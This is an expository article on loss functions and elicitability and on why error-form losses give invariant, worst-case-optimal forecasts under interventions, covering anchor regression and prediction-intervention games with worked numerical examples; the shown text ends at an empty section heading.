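# Loss functions for invariant and worst-case robust forecasts of the mean and quantiles, and why squared error is special

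## Point forecasts, loss functions and shifted data

A point forecast is a single number that predicts an unknown quantity, such as tomorrow's highest temperature, the cost of next year's claims on an insurance policy, or the number of days a patient will spend in hospital. Forecasters usually build a function that computes this number from things they can already observe, called the inputs. To judge the function, they compare its forecasts with the outcomes and penalize each miss according to a rule called a loss function. Squared error sets the penalty to the square of the miss, and absolute error sets it to the size of the miss.

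People often apply a forecasting function to inputs that look different from the data it was built from. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, give the example of a car insurer that sets prices using the probability of a claim, predicted from the car's colour and number of safety features. Customers who can query the price have a reason to change both. Adding safety features makes a claim less likely, but changing the colour affects only the prediction. Inputs and outcomes can also drift when nobody is trying to influence the forecast. Henzi, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Probabilistic Prediction*, mention forecasts of how long patients stay in intensive care, which became less accurate as treatments and organisation changed.

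If the outcome is a stable function of the inputs plus noise with a fixed distribution, then under losses that depend only on the forecast error, a single forecasting function does equally well wherever the inputs move, and no other function has a smaller worst-case loss. Squared error is the only such loss that targets the mean whatever the noise distribution. An asymmetric version of absolute error plays the same role for quantiles (the 0.9-quantile is the value that the outcome stays below nine times in ten).

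### Loss functions and functionals

The loss $L(t, y)$ is the penalty for forecasting $t$ when $y$ occurs, so smaller is better. Much of the forecasting literature uses the term "scoring function" instead. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer, 2022), a guide for actuaries, uses "loss" for fitting a model and "scoring function" for evaluating one, but the mathematical object is the same. A loss has error form if it depends on forecast and outcome only through their difference, $L(t,y) = \ell(y-t)$. Squared error $(y-t)^2$ and absolute error $|y-t|$ have this form. Absolute percentage error, $|(t-y)/y|$, does not, because it penalizes a miss of 5 ten times as much when the outcome is 10 as when it is 100.

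Since the outcome $Y$ is uncertain, a forecaster with full knowledge would have a whole probability distribution $F$ for it, and a point forecast must condense that distribution into one number. A functional $T$ is a rule for doing so, such as taking the mean or the median. The definition that ties losses to functionals runs as follows. A loss is consistent for $T$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_F[L(T(F), Y)] \le \mathbb{E}_F[L(t, Y)]$$

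for every forecast $t$ and every distribution $F$ in the class under study, so that nobody can expect to do better than by reporting $T(F)$. It is strictly consistent if every other forecast does worse. A loss elicits a functional when it is strictly consistent for it, and a functional is elicitable if some loss elicits it.

Squared error elicits the mean. Adding and subtracting $\mathbb{E}[Y]$ inside the square gives

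$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-t)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (\mathbb{E}[Y]-t)^2,$$

because the cross term averages to zero. The forecaster controls only the second part, which vanishes at $t = \mathbb{E}[Y]$ and nowhere else. (The argument needs a finite variance.)

Under absolute error, raising the forecast from $t$ by a small amount $\delta$ reduces the loss by $\delta$ for outcomes above $t$ and increases it by $\delta$ for the rest. The expected loss therefore changes by about $\delta\,[P(Y \le t) - P(Y > t)]$. It falls while less than half of the probability lies below the forecast and rises once more than half does, so the best forecast is the median.

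The mean and the median can be far apart. Let $Y$ be 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4, so that the mean is 4 and the median is 0. The forecast 4 has an expected squared error of 24, compared with 40 for the forecast 0. Under absolute error, the forecast 0 is better, with an expected error of 4.0 compared with 4.8 for the forecast 4.

Some functionals, such as the variance, have no loss that elicits them. If a forecast minimises expected loss under two distributions, it also minimises expected loss under any mixture of them, because the expected loss under the mixture is a weighted average of the two. An outcome that is certainly 0 and an outcome that is certainly 1 both have variance 0, so a loss that elicited the variance would make 0 the best forecast for each. It would then also make 0 the best forecast for a fair coin toss between them, even though the coin toss has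 variance 1/4.

### When the loss and the target do not match

Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows what goes wrong when the person who asks for a forecast and the person who scores it have different functionals in mind. He simulates a volatile asset value $Y_t = Z_t^2$, where $Z_t$ is normal with mean zero and a variance $\sigma_t^2$ that changes from day to day. Each day's variance is a fifth of the previous day's asset value, plus three quarters of the previous day's variance, plus a constant 0.05, so a turbulent day tends to bring on another. The long-run average of $\sigma_t^2$ is 1. Three forecasters compete over 100,000 days. The "statistician" knows the process and today's variance, and forecasts the true conditional mean, $\sigma_t^2$. The "optimist" always forecasts 5 and the "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Gneiting then adds "Mr. Bayes", who knows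 as much as the statistician and also learns beforehand which loss will apply, and so issues the best forecast for that loss. The average losses are these (relative error is the miss divided by the forecast):

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |
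| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The statistician, who knows everything about the process, scores slightly worse under absolute error than a forecaster who predicts 0.05 every day, and worse under relative error than the optimist.

A single day with $\sigma_t^2 = 1$ is enough to explain the result for absolute error. The outcome is then the square of a standard normal variable, which is strongly skewed, with mean 1 and median 0.455. The statistician's forecast of 1 exceeds the outcome about 68% of the time, and the pessimist's forecast of 0.05 exceeds it about 18% of the time. Both forecasts are far from the median, on opposite sides, and their expected absolute errors are almost equal, at 0.968 and 0.962. Mr. Bayes forecasts the median, $0.455\,\sigma_t^2$, and has an expected absolute error of 0.86. The statistician also knows the correct distribution, but she does worse because she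 forecasts its mean, while the median minimizes expected absolute error.

Gneiting traces the remedy to the meteorologists Murphy and Daan, who proposed in 1985 that forecasters should receive a "directive", such as "forecast the expected (or mean) value of the variable". The evaluator must then use a loss whose expected value is minimised by following the directive. Murphy and Daan called such a loss consistent for that directive. Alternatively, the evaluator can announce the loss in advance and let the forecasters work out the best response, as Mr. Bayes does. Gneiting considers it meaningless to ask for "a forecast" and pick a loss afterwards. Murphy's 1993 paper *What is a good forecast?* uses "consistency" in a different sense, for the match between what forecasters privately judge and what they publish.

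The mismatch is a practical concern because fields differ widely in how they score forecasts. Gneiting found that 58 of the 63 articles that scored forecasts in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review* used squared error. In a 2007 survey of businesses that he reproduces, 9% of respondents used squared error, 36% absolute error and 44% absolute percentage error.

### Risk, and where it comes from

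With inputs $X$ in play, the forecast is a function $\mu$, and its risk is its expected loss when inputs and outcomes together follow a distribution $P$:

$$R_P(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_P[L(\mu(X), Y)].$$

Fissler and colleagues explain that one can minimise the risk separately at each value of $X$. The best function therefore maps each $x$ to the target functional of the distribution of $Y$ given $X = x$. Under squared error, this is the conditional mean, $\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid X = x]$.

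A consistent loss for the mean guarantees that the conditional mean under $P$ is the best forecast under $P$, but not that it is best under a different distribution. To draw conclusions about other distributions, we need to specify how they differ from $P$ and what stays the same.

Henzi and colleagues start from a general model in which $X$ has an arbitrary distribution and a fixed mechanism produces $Y$ from $X$ and a noise variable. Their case for point forecasts is the additive noise model,

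$$Y \leftarrow \mu^*(X) + e,$$

where the arrow marks an assignment: set $X$ to another value and the same rule still yields $Y$. The function $\mu^*$ is the structural function. The equation alone leaves it undetermined up to a constant, since one could move 3 units from the noise into the function without changing $Y$. The condition $T(e) = 0$ settles the constant. For a mean forecast the noise has mean zero, for a median forecast it has median zero, and so on for other quantiles.

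An intervention is a change in how $X$ comes about that leaves $\mu^*$ and $e$ alone. In symbols, a new input $X^{\text{int}} = g(X)$ takes the place of $X$, where $g$ may be fixed or random, and the outcome becomes

$$Y^{\text{int}} \leftarrow \mu^*(X^{\text{int}}) + e.$$

If $g$ returns the same value $x$ for everyone, this is the hard intervention $do(X = x)$. If it adds a random amount $U$ to each input, it is a shift intervention. Interventions can happen without an experimenter, as when the insurer's customers intervene on their own cars. Where the data come from several sources, such as hospitals or years, each source is an environment with its own $g$ and therefore its own distribution of $X$.

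The model allows $e$ to depend on $X$ in the training data, which causes most of the difficulty. Suppose doctors give higher doses of a drug to sicker patients, and the data contain the dose and the length of stay but not the severity of the illness. Patients on high doses will stay longer than the dose itself accounts for. Severity is a hidden confounder, an unobserved variable that affects both $X$ and $Y$. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) models this with a hidden variable $H$ that enters both assignments, $X := h_2(H, \varepsilon_X)$ and $Y := \mu^*(X) + h_1(H, \varepsilon_Y)$, so that the noise $e$ is the term $h_1(H, \varepsilon_Y)$. An intervention on $X$ keeps the distribution of $Y$ given both $X$ and $H$, but it may change the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ alone, which is all the forecaster observes. *Boosted Control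 Functions* (Gnecco, Peters and colleagues, 2023) describes how a change in the inputs under hidden confounding therefore produces both covariate shift, in which the distribution of $X$ changes, and concept shift, in which the relation between $X$ and $Y$ that one would estimate from data changes.

Now let $\mathcal{P}$ be a class of distributions of $(X, Y)$, for instance all those that interventions can produce. A forecast $\tilde\mu$ is invariant over $\mathcal{P}$ for the loss $L$ if its risk is the same throughout:

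$$\mathbb{E}_P[L(\tilde\mu(X), Y)] = \mathbb{E}_{P'}[L(\tilde\mu(X), Y)] \quad \text{for all } P, P' \in \mathcal{P}.$$

Invariance on its own is no great recommendation, since a forecast that is equally terrible everywhere has it too. The second property is robustness, also called minimax optimality. For each candidate function, find the distribution in $\mathcal{P}$ where its risk is largest; a robust forecast is one for which this largest risk is as small as possible. For an invariant forecast the largest risk is just the common risk, so the condition of Henzi and colleagues amounts to

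$$R_P(\tilde\mu) \le \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{P}} R_Q(\mu)$$

for every (measurable) forecasting function $\mu$, where the right-hand side is the largest risk of $\mu$ over the class. They prove that, with an error-form loss strictly consistent for $T$, the structural function is the only forecast with both properties over the class of all interventions.

The minimax solution depends on the class $\mathcal{P}$ of distributions. Christiansen and colleagues note that if $\mathcal{P}$ contains only the training distribution, the minimax problem under squared error reduces to ordinary risk minimisation, and the conditional mean solves it.

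### A running example

One small model serves to put numbers on these definitions. Let $\mu^*(x) = x$, so that

$$Y = X + e,$$

and let $X$ and $e$ both be standard normal in the training data, with correlation 0.8. A hidden confounder can produce exactly this: take three independent standard normal variables $H$, $\varepsilon_X$ and $\varepsilon_Y$, and set $X = \sqrt{0.8}\,H + \sqrt{0.2}\,\varepsilon_X$ and $e = \sqrt{0.8}\,H + \sqrt{0.2}\,\varepsilon_Y$.

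For standard normal variables with correlation 0.8, the mean of $e$ given $X$ is $0.8X$, and the variance left over is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. The conditional mean of the outcome is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] = X + 0.8X = 1.8X,$$

with squared-error risk 0.36. The structural function $\mu^*(x) = x$ leaves the whole noise term as its error and has risk $\mathbb{E}[e^2] = 1$, nearly three times as much.

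The same numbers come out of the risk of an arbitrary straight-line forecast $bx$. Its error is $(1-b)X + e$, so in training its risk is

$$(1-b)^2 + 1.6\,(1-b) + 1.$$

At $b = 1$ the first two terms vanish and the risk is 1. Raising $b$ to 1.8 adds 0.64 through the first term and subtracts 1.28 through the second. The second term comes from the covariance between input and noise. Because a large $X$ tends to come with a large $e$, a line that overstates the effect of $X$ predicts part of the noise. Absolute error gives the same ranking, since the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ is symmetric and its median is also $1.8X$. The mean absolute errors are about 0.48 for $1.8x$ and 0.80 for $x$.

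The mean outcome is $1.8x$ when we observe $X = x$ in the training data, but $x$ when we set $X = x$. Among training cases with $X = 2$, the outcome is normal with mean 3.6 and variance 0.36. Under $do(X = 2)$, it is normal with mean 2 and variance 1, because setting $X$ to 2 gives no information about the noise.

We cannot tell from training data of this kind which function is structural. In these data, $X$ and $Y$ are jointly normal with variances 1 and 3.6 and covariance 1.8. A model without a confounder, $Y = 1.8X + e'$, gives the same distribution when $e'$ is normal noise with variance 0.36, independent of $X$.

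## Why a loss on the error alone gives constant and worst-case optimal risk

In the training data of the running example, the structural forecast $x$ has risk 1 and the conditional mean $1.8x$ has risk 0.36. Proposition 1 of Henzi and colleagues gives a reason to prefer the first forecast when the inputs may move. For the additive noise model, with or without hidden confounding, it assumes that

- the functional $T$ of the noise distribution is zero, $T(e) = 0$;
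- the loss is strictly consistent for $T$;
- the loss has error form, $L(t,y) = \ell(y-t)$;
- the noise has a finite expected loss, $\mathbb{E}[\ell(e)]$;
- the class $\mathcal{P}$ contains the distributions of $(X,Y)$ under all interventions on $X$, including $do(X=x)$ for every value $x$.

Under these assumptions $\mu^*$ is the only forecasting function that is both invariant and minimax over $\mathcal{P}$.

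An intervention replaces $X$ with some $X^{\text{int}}$, and the outcome becomes $\mu^*(X^{\text{int}}) + e$. The forecast $\mu^*(X^{\text{int}})$ therefore has error $e$ and loss $\ell(e)$ under every intervention. Since interventions do not change the distribution of $e$, the risk of $\mu^*$ is $\mathbb{E}[\ell(e)]$ for every distribution in $\mathcal{P}$.

Now take any other function $\mu$ and any input value $x$. Under $do(X=x)$ the outcome is $\mu^*(x) + e$, so the error of $\mu$ is $e - (\mu(x) - \mu^*(x))$. Write

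$$r(t) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(e - t)]$$

for the expected loss of someone who forecasts the noise itself with the constant $t$. The risk of $\mu$ under $do(X=x)$ is then $r(\mu(x) - \mu^*(x))$. Strict consistency and $T(e) = 0$ together mean that $r$ has its smallest value at $t = 0$ and nowhere else. Hence

$$\sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R_P(\mu) \;\ge\; r(\mu(x) - \mu^*(x)) \;\ge\; r(0) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(e)],$$

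and the second inequality is strict unless $\mu(x) = \mu^*(x)$. The value $x$ was arbitrary, so a function that departs from $\mu^*$ at even one point has a larger worst-case risk.

For squared error, $r(t) = \mathbb{E}[e^2] + t^2$. The conditional mean in the running example lies $0.8x$ above the structural function, so its risk under $do(X=x)$ is $1 + 0.64x^2$. At $x = 3$ it forecasts 5.4 for an outcome that averages 3, and its risk is 6.76, compared with 1 for the structural function. The structural function also has the lower expected absolute error there, 0.80 compared with 2.41 for the conditional mean.

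### Where the proof uses each assumption

Because the loss depends only on the error, the loss of $\mu^*$ depends only on the noise, and a single function $r$ gives the risk of a wrong forecast at every $x$. Under absolute percentage error, even the risk of $\mu^*$ would vary with $x$. The additive form of the noise matters for the same reason. If the spread of the noise depended on the inputs, so would the distribution of the error of $\mu^*$.

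Strict consistency makes the optimal forecast unique. Without it, several forecasts can be optimal. Suppose the noise is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and the loss is absolute error. Every constant between $-1$ and $1$ is then a median of the noise, with expected loss 1. The forecasts $\mu^*(x)$ and $\mu^*(x) + 0.5$ therefore have the same risk everywhere, and so the same worst-case risk.

The proof also needs every do-intervention to rule out every wrong function. Let $\mathcal{P}$ contain only the training distribution of the running example and $do(X=3)$. A forecast that equals 3 at $x = 3$ and $1.8x$ everywhere else has risk 0.36 in training and 1 under the intervention. The structural function has risk 1 under both distributions, so the two tie for the smallest worst-case risk.

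A tie is still a kind of optimality, and it takes very little to get it. Christiansen and colleagues prove, for squared error, that the structural function is minimax as soon as the class contains a single intervention that makes $X$ independent of the hidden variables. They call such an intervention confounding-removing. Their argument splits the risk of a forecast $\mu$ into three parts:

$$R_P(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_P[(\mu^*(X) - \mu(X))^2] + \mathbb{E}[e^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}_P[e\,(\mu^*(X) - \mu(X))].$$

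The risk of $\mu^*$ is the middle term alone, which no intervention changes. The first term is never negative, so another function can have a smaller risk than $\mu^*$ only if the last term is negative, which requires dependence between the noise and the inputs. In training, the last term is $-1.28$ for the forecast $1.8x$. A confounding-removing intervention sets it to zero, and then no function has a risk below $\mathbb{E}[e^2]$. The same argument applies to any error-form loss that satisfies the conditions of the proposition, because when $X$ and $e$ are independent, the risk of $\mu$ is the average of $r(\mu(X) - \mu^*(X))$, which is at least $r(0)$, the risk of $\mu^*$.

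The result still holds under hidden confounding. The first half of the proof uses only the marginal distribution of the noise, so it does not matter how the noise depends on $X$. The second half uses do-interventions, which make $X$ a constant and therefore independent of every other variable. The risk of $\mu^*$ would stay the same even if someone chose the inputs with full knowledge of the hidden confounder, as long as they did not change the noise.

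Invariance does not appear in the second half either. Over the class of all interventions, minimax optimality alone determines $\mu^*$, and constant risk follows.

### The loss sets only the offset of the curve

Because the condition $T(e) = 0$ only settles the constant in $\mu^*$, we can do without it. Suppose that $\ell$ is any error-form loss for which $r$ has a unique minimum, at some constant $d$. We can move $d$ from the noise into the function,

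$$Y \leftarrow [\mu^*(X) + d] + (e - d),$$

and repeat the proof. The forecast $\mu^* + d$ has risk $r(d)$ under every intervention, and every other function has a larger worst-case risk. This holds for one given noise distribution, and it makes no difference whether the loss elicits some recognisable functional in general.

The choice among error-form losses only moves the whole forecast curve up or down. Suppose the noise is skewed, distributed as an exponential variable with mean 1, minus 1. Its mean is 0, its median is $\ln 2 - 1 = -0.31$ and its 0.9-quantile is $\ln 10 - 1 = 1.30$. With $\mu^*(x) = x$, the forecasts are parallel lines, with $x$ for squared error, $x - 0.31$ for absolute error, and $x + 1.30$ for the asymmetric piecewise linear loss for the 0.9-quantile.

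The size of the offset can depend on the noise as well as on the loss. For example, the loss $\ell(u) = e^{u} - u - 1$ penalizes outcomes far above the forecast much more heavily than outcomes far below it. For normal noise with mean zero and variance $s^2$, the best constant is $s^2/2$, so the forecast is $x + 0.5$ in the running example and would be $x + 2$ if the noise had variance 4. Squared error is the only error-form loss that keeps the curve at the mean for every noise distribution.

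### Constant risk does not single out the structural function

In the running example, the forecast $x + c$ has error $e - c$ under every intervention, confounded or not, and its squared-error risk is always $1 + c^2$. The forecast $x + 10$ is therefore invariant even though its risk is 101, and only the minimax condition selects $c = 0$.

If we looked at do-interventions alone, there would be even more invariant forecasts. Let a forecast be $x + c$ when $x \ge 0$ and $x - c$ when $x < 0$. At each fixed $x$ it misses the structural function by exactly $c$, so its risk is $1 + c^2$ under every do-intervention. In the training data, though, the sign of $X$ carries information about the noise. The risk there is

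$$1 + c^2 - 2c\,\mathbb{E}[e \cdot \mathrm{sign}(X)] = 1 + c^2 - 1.28\,c,$$

since $\mathbb{E}[e \cdot \mathrm{sign}(X)] = 0.8\,\mathbb{E}|X| = 0.64$. With $c = 0.5$ the risk is 0.61 in training and 1.25 under any do-intervention. It rises to 1.89 under the intervention that gives each case the input $-X$ in place of $X$, because the forecast then adds 0.5 mostly where the noise is negative.

A forecast with constant squared-error risk under all do-interventions must equal either $x + c$ or $x - c$ at each point, for one value of $c$. Confounded interventions rule out forecasts that use both signs. Suppose the sign is plus at $x_1$ and minus at $x_2$. An intervention that sends cases with positive $X$ to $x_1$ and all others to $x_2$ lowers the risk to $1 + c^2 - 1.28c$, so the risk is not constant. The invariant forecasts in the running example are therefore exactly the parallel lines $x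 + c$. If the noise were independent of the inputs, the forecasts that switch signs would be invariant too.

### Shifts of limited size

The class of all interventions includes ones that may never happen, such as setting every patient's dose to a thousand times its usual value. A forecaster who is sure that the inputs will move only a little can do better than $\mu^*$.

Add an independent random amount $U$ to each input, with mean zero and variance $v$. The forecast $bx$ then has the error $(1-b)(X+U) + e$, and under squared error its risk is

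$$(1-b)^2(1+v) + 1.6\,(1-b) + 1.$$

With $b = 1.8$, the conditional mean has risk $0.36 + 0.64v$, which is below the structural function's risk of 1 when $v < 1$. The two forecasts have equal risk when the added variance equals the inputs' training variance.

Now suppose the forecaster knows that $v$ is at most 1. The risk of $bx$ grows with $v$, so the worst case is $v = 1$, where the risk is $2(1-b)^2 + 1.6(1-b) + 1$. This is smallest at $b = 1.4$, where it is 0.68. Both $x$ and $1.8x$ have a worst-case risk of 1 over the same shifts.

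| Forecast | Training | $v = 1$ | $v = 3$ | $v = 9$ | $do(X=3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $1.4x$ | 0.52 | 0.68 | 1 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| $1.8x$ | 0.36 | 1 | 2.28 | 6.12 | 6.76 |

No function has a lower worst-case risk than the line $1.4x$. When $U$ is normal with variance 1, the shifted input and the outcome are jointly normal, and the conditional mean of the outcome is 1.4 times the shifted input. Every function has a risk of at least 0.68 under this distribution, and the risk of $1.4x$ is at most 0.68 for every shift in the class.

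The same calculation with a general bound $V$ on the variance gives the slope $1 + 0.8/(1+V)$ and the worst-case risk $1 - 0.64/(1+V)$. For $V = 3$ these are 1.2 and 0.84, and for $V = 9$ they are 1.08 and 0.94. As the permitted shifts grow, the best forecast approaches the structural function and its advantage over that function disappears. Christiansen and colleagues prove a general version for linear functions. If the class contains interventions that spread the inputs without limit in every direction, the structural function is the unique minimax solution, even though the confounding remains.

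### Anchor regression

To find the slope 1.4 we had to know that the covariance between $X$ and $e$ is 0.8, which we cannot learn from the training data of the running example. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, get around this problem with an extra variable $A$, the anchor, which the forecaster observes during training. The anchor influences the other variables, and nothing in the system influences it. It might be the hospital a record came from or the batch of an experiment.

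Put an anchor into the running example. Let there be two hospitals of equal size, with $A = 1$ in one and $A = -1$ in the other, and let the habits of each hospital move the doses by that amount. The recorded input is now $X + A$, and the outcome is $Y = X + A + e$. The error of a forecast with slope $b$ is

$$(1-b)(X+A) + e = \underbrace{(1-b)A}_{\text{differs between hospitals}} + \underbrace{(1-b)X + e}_{\text{varies within a hospital}}.$$

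Anchor regression minimises the mean square of the within-hospital part plus $\gamma$ times the mean square of the between-hospital part, where the forecaster picks the number $\gamma \ge 0$. Here that is

$$(1-b)^2 + 1.6\,(1-b) + 1 + \gamma\,(1-b)^2.$$

This is the risk from the previous calculation with $v$ replaced by $\gamma$. By minimising it, the forecaster minimises the worst-case risk over all shifts that replace $A$ and have mean square at most $\gamma$. She can compute both parts without knowing the structural function or the covariance of 0.8, because she knows which hospital each record came from.

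Three familiar estimators are special cases. At $\gamma = 0$ the slope is 1.8, the slope within each hospital. At $\gamma = 1$ the formula is the mean squared error, so the slope is 1.4, the least squares slope on the pooled data. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the slope tends to 1, the instrumental variables estimate, which is the difference between the two hospitals' average outcomes divided by the difference between their average inputs.

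The general theorem of Rothenhäusler and colleagues covers linear systems with many inputs, hidden variables and feedback loops. For every coefficient vector $b$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[((\mathrm{Id} - P_A)(Y - X^\top b))^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_A(Y - X^\top b))^2\big] = \sup_{u \in C^\gamma} \mathbb{E}_u\big[(Y - X^\top b)^2\big],$$

where $P_A$ takes the part of a variable that is linear in the anchor, $\mathrm{Id} - P_A$ takes the rest, and $\mathbb{E}_u$ is the expectation after a shift $u$. The set $C^\gamma$ holds the shifts that point in directions in which the anchor already moved the system during training, up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as strongly. Nothing protects the forecast against shifts in other directions. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, restate the result for random shifts, with a bound on their mean square, which is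 the form that matches the variable $U$ above.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a model in which $X = A + H + \varepsilon_X$ and $Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$. The anchor $A$ is again $\pm 1$, and the hidden $H$ and the two noise terms are independent standard normal variables. Least squares gives a slope of $5/3$, regression within the levels of $A$ gives 2, and instrumental variables give the structural slope of 1. They then replace $A$ with a constant shift of 1.8. The model's equations imply mean squared errors of 4.66 for least squares, 6.24 for regression within levels and 5 for instrumental variables. Anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ has a slope of $9/7$ and an error of 4.29. It minimizes the worst-case error over shifts of up to $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, and the structural slope has a lower error only when the shift exceeds about 3.46.

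The forecaster still has to choose $\gamma$, which amounts to guessing how far the inputs will move. For Gaussian data, Rothenhäusler and colleagues also link $\gamma$ to a quantile of the mean squared error. The mean squared error in a hospital with anchor $A$ is the within-hospital part plus $(1-b)^2A^2$. If anchors follow a standard normal distribution across hospitals, $A^2$ is below 3.84 in 95% of hospitals, so anchor regression with $\gamma = 3.84$ minimises the 95th percentile of the hospitals' mean squared errors.

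Unlike an instrument, the anchor may act directly on the outcome or on the hidden variables. When it does, the estimator no longer approaches the structural slope as $\gamma$ grows, but the worst-case guarantee still holds. Rothenhäusler and colleagues include a case where the shifts reach the hidden confounder, and the structural slope had a larger error than least squares, within-level regression, and anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ at every strength of shift. This is consistent with Proposition 1, because a shift in the confounder changes the noise and the proposition covers only interventions that leave the noise unchanged.

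Oberst and colleagues study a forecaster who sees only a noisy measurement of the anchor. The method still gives her a guarantee, but for a smaller set of shifts. When half of the measurement's variance is error, setting $\gamma = 5$ for an anchor with variance 1 protects against shifts with a mean square of up to 3. She usually cannot tell from the data how much of the variance is error. With two measurements whose errors are independent, Oberst and colleagues recover the full guarantee.

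### When the assumed range of shifts is wrong

A forecast such as $1.4x$ depends on an assumption about the future, and Christiansen and colleagues analyze what happens when that assumption is wrong. If a forecast is minimax for some set of interventions and the interventions that actually occur belong to that set, its worst-case risk over them is no larger than that of the structural function. If some fall outside the set, it can be larger. In the running example, $1.4x$ is minimax for $v$ up to 1 and has the same risk as the structural function $x$ at $v = 3$, so the forecaster can underestimate the variance of the shift by a factor of three before $x$ would have been the better forecast.

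They also bound how far such a forecast can be from the structural function. If the worst-case risk of $\mu$ is no larger than that of $\mu^*$, the mean square of $\mu^*(X) - \mu(X)$ is at most $4\sigma^2$ under every intervention in the class, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. This holds because the difference between two forecasts equals the difference between their errors. Each error has a root mean square of at most $\sigma$, so their difference has a root mean square of at most $2\sigma$.

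A more serious obstacle is that the proposition assumes that $\mu^*$ is known at every $x$, while interventions can push the inputs outside the range of the training data. Suppose the data, perhaps with the help of an instrument, determine $\mu^*$ exactly within that range, and we know only that it is continuous elsewhere. Then for any forecast and any number $c$, there is a model consistent with the training data under which the forecast's worst-case risk exceeds the best possible worst-case risk by at least $c$.

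A limit on the slope of $\mu^*$ bounds the error from extrapolating beyond the training range. Two functions that agree on the training range and have slopes of at most $K$ can differ by at most $2\delta K$ at a distance $\delta$ outside it. When all interventions are confounding-removing, the excess in worst-case risk is therefore at most $4\delta^2K^2$. With slopes of up to 2 and inputs half a unit outside the range, this bound is 4, four times the noise variance in the running example. No slope limit is needed if the structural function belongs to a class, such as straight lines, whose members we can reconstruct from their values on the training range.

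Forecasts between the structural function and the conditional mean can also fail when an intervention changes the link between the inputs and the confounder. The interventions $X + U$ keep that link as it was in training, which is why we could calculate their effect. Christiansen and colleagues construct a linear model in which an intervention instead sets $X$ to a multiple of the hidden variable $H$. The training data do not determine the scale of $H$, so the new inputs could be of any size. Every slope except the structural one can then do arbitrarily badly, even though the data identify the structural slope.

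### Inputs that the outcome affects

Proposition 1 allows for interventions that set any input to any value. In many applications, interventions cannot change some of the inputs, and a few of those may carry information about the outcome because the outcome influences them. Suppose $Y = X + e$ without confounding, where $X$ and $e$ are independent standard normal variables. Add a second input $Z = Y + \eta$, which could be a noisy early reading of the outcome, where $\eta$ is another independent standard normal variable. The forecast $(X+Z)/2$ has the error $(e - \eta)/2$ and the risk 0.5 under every intervention on $X$. The structural forecast $x$ is also invariant, but its risk is 1. If somebody tampers with the reading and sets $Z = 4$, the risk of $(X+Z)/2$ rises to 5.25.

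Kühne and colleagues study which inputs a forecaster should use in this situation. They model it as a game in which a leader publishes a forecasting function, and a follower sees it and then intervenes on certain inputs for their own purposes, as the car insurer's customers do. The leader knows the causal graph (which variables directly influence which) and which inputs the follower can change. The follower cannot act on the outcome directly.

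A cautious strategy is to use only the parents of $Y$, the inputs that influence it directly. If the outcome is a function of its parents plus independent noise with mean zero, the leader's squared-error risk equals the noise variance whatever the follower does. Kühne and colleagues show that a larger set of inputs, the stable blanket, is never worse. It adds each input that $Y$ directly influences, unless the follower can change that input or any variable upstream of it that $Y$ influences. It also adds the other parents of these inputs. In the example above, if the follower can change only $X$, the stable blanket contains $X$ and $Z$.

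The distribution of $Y$ given the stable blanket is the same after every permitted intervention. The conditional mean of $Y$ given the stable blanket has the smallest risk in every environment among all forecasts that don't use the inputs open to manipulation. In the game itself, it also does at least as well as the conditional mean given the parents when the follower wants to maximise the leader's risk, or to push the average forecast up or down at some cost. When the follower has other aims, the conditional mean given the parents can do better.

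When the leader does not know what the follower wants, the worst-case risk over all permitted interventions is a useful upper limit on the leader's risk. Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable-blanket forecast minimises this worst-case risk among all forecasting functions, including those that use the manipulable inputs, under one condition. For every permitted intervention, there must be another that leaves the distribution of the stable blanket unchanged and makes the remaining inputs useless for predicting $Y$ once the stable blanket is known.

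The proof resembles the second half of the proof of Proposition 1. Under the second intervention, no forecast has a smaller risk than the stable-blanket forecast. The stable-blanket forecast has the same risk under both interventions, because the distribution of its inputs and the distribution of the outcome given those inputs are unchanged. This comparison does not require constant risk over the whole class, so the result holds for every loss that is strictly consistent for the mean, including losses that do not depend on the error alone.

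The condition does not always hold. Kühne and colleagues give a counterexample in which $Y$ is a fair coin toss and the follower controls an input $X_2$. Another input, $X_1$, equals $Y$ when $X_2 = 0$ and is wrong with probability $p < 1/2$ when $X_2 = 1$. Because $X_1$ depends on $X_2$, which the follower can set in response to $Y$, the stable blanket is empty and the corresponding forecast is always 1/2, with a squared-error risk of 0.25. But the follower can raise the error probability of $X_1$ only to $p$, so a forecast that uses both inputs has a risk of at most $p(1-p)$ under every intervention, or 0.09 when $p = 0.1$. For squared error, Kühne and colleagues prove that every causal graph with this kind of structure has some model for which the stable blanket is suboptimal.

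They also tested the strategies on a physical device, a tunnel in which sensors measure light from a source of adjustable colour. The task was to predict a yes-or-no outcome derived from one infrared sensor. The follower tried to lower the average forecast by choosing from up to 49 settings that altered the readings of two other sensors. It succeeded only against the forecast that used all inputs, which also had the largest error under strong interventions. Choosing the inputs was harder than the theory suggests. In the partial causal graph available for the device, the stable blanket consisted of the colour settings alone, but statistical tests contradicted some of the independences that this graph implies, perhaps because background light reaches all the sensors. A method that selected inputs from data in three training environments added two sensor readings to the colour settings, and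 its forecast had the lowest error except when the follower had very few settings to choose from.

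## Why squared error is the only such loss for the mean

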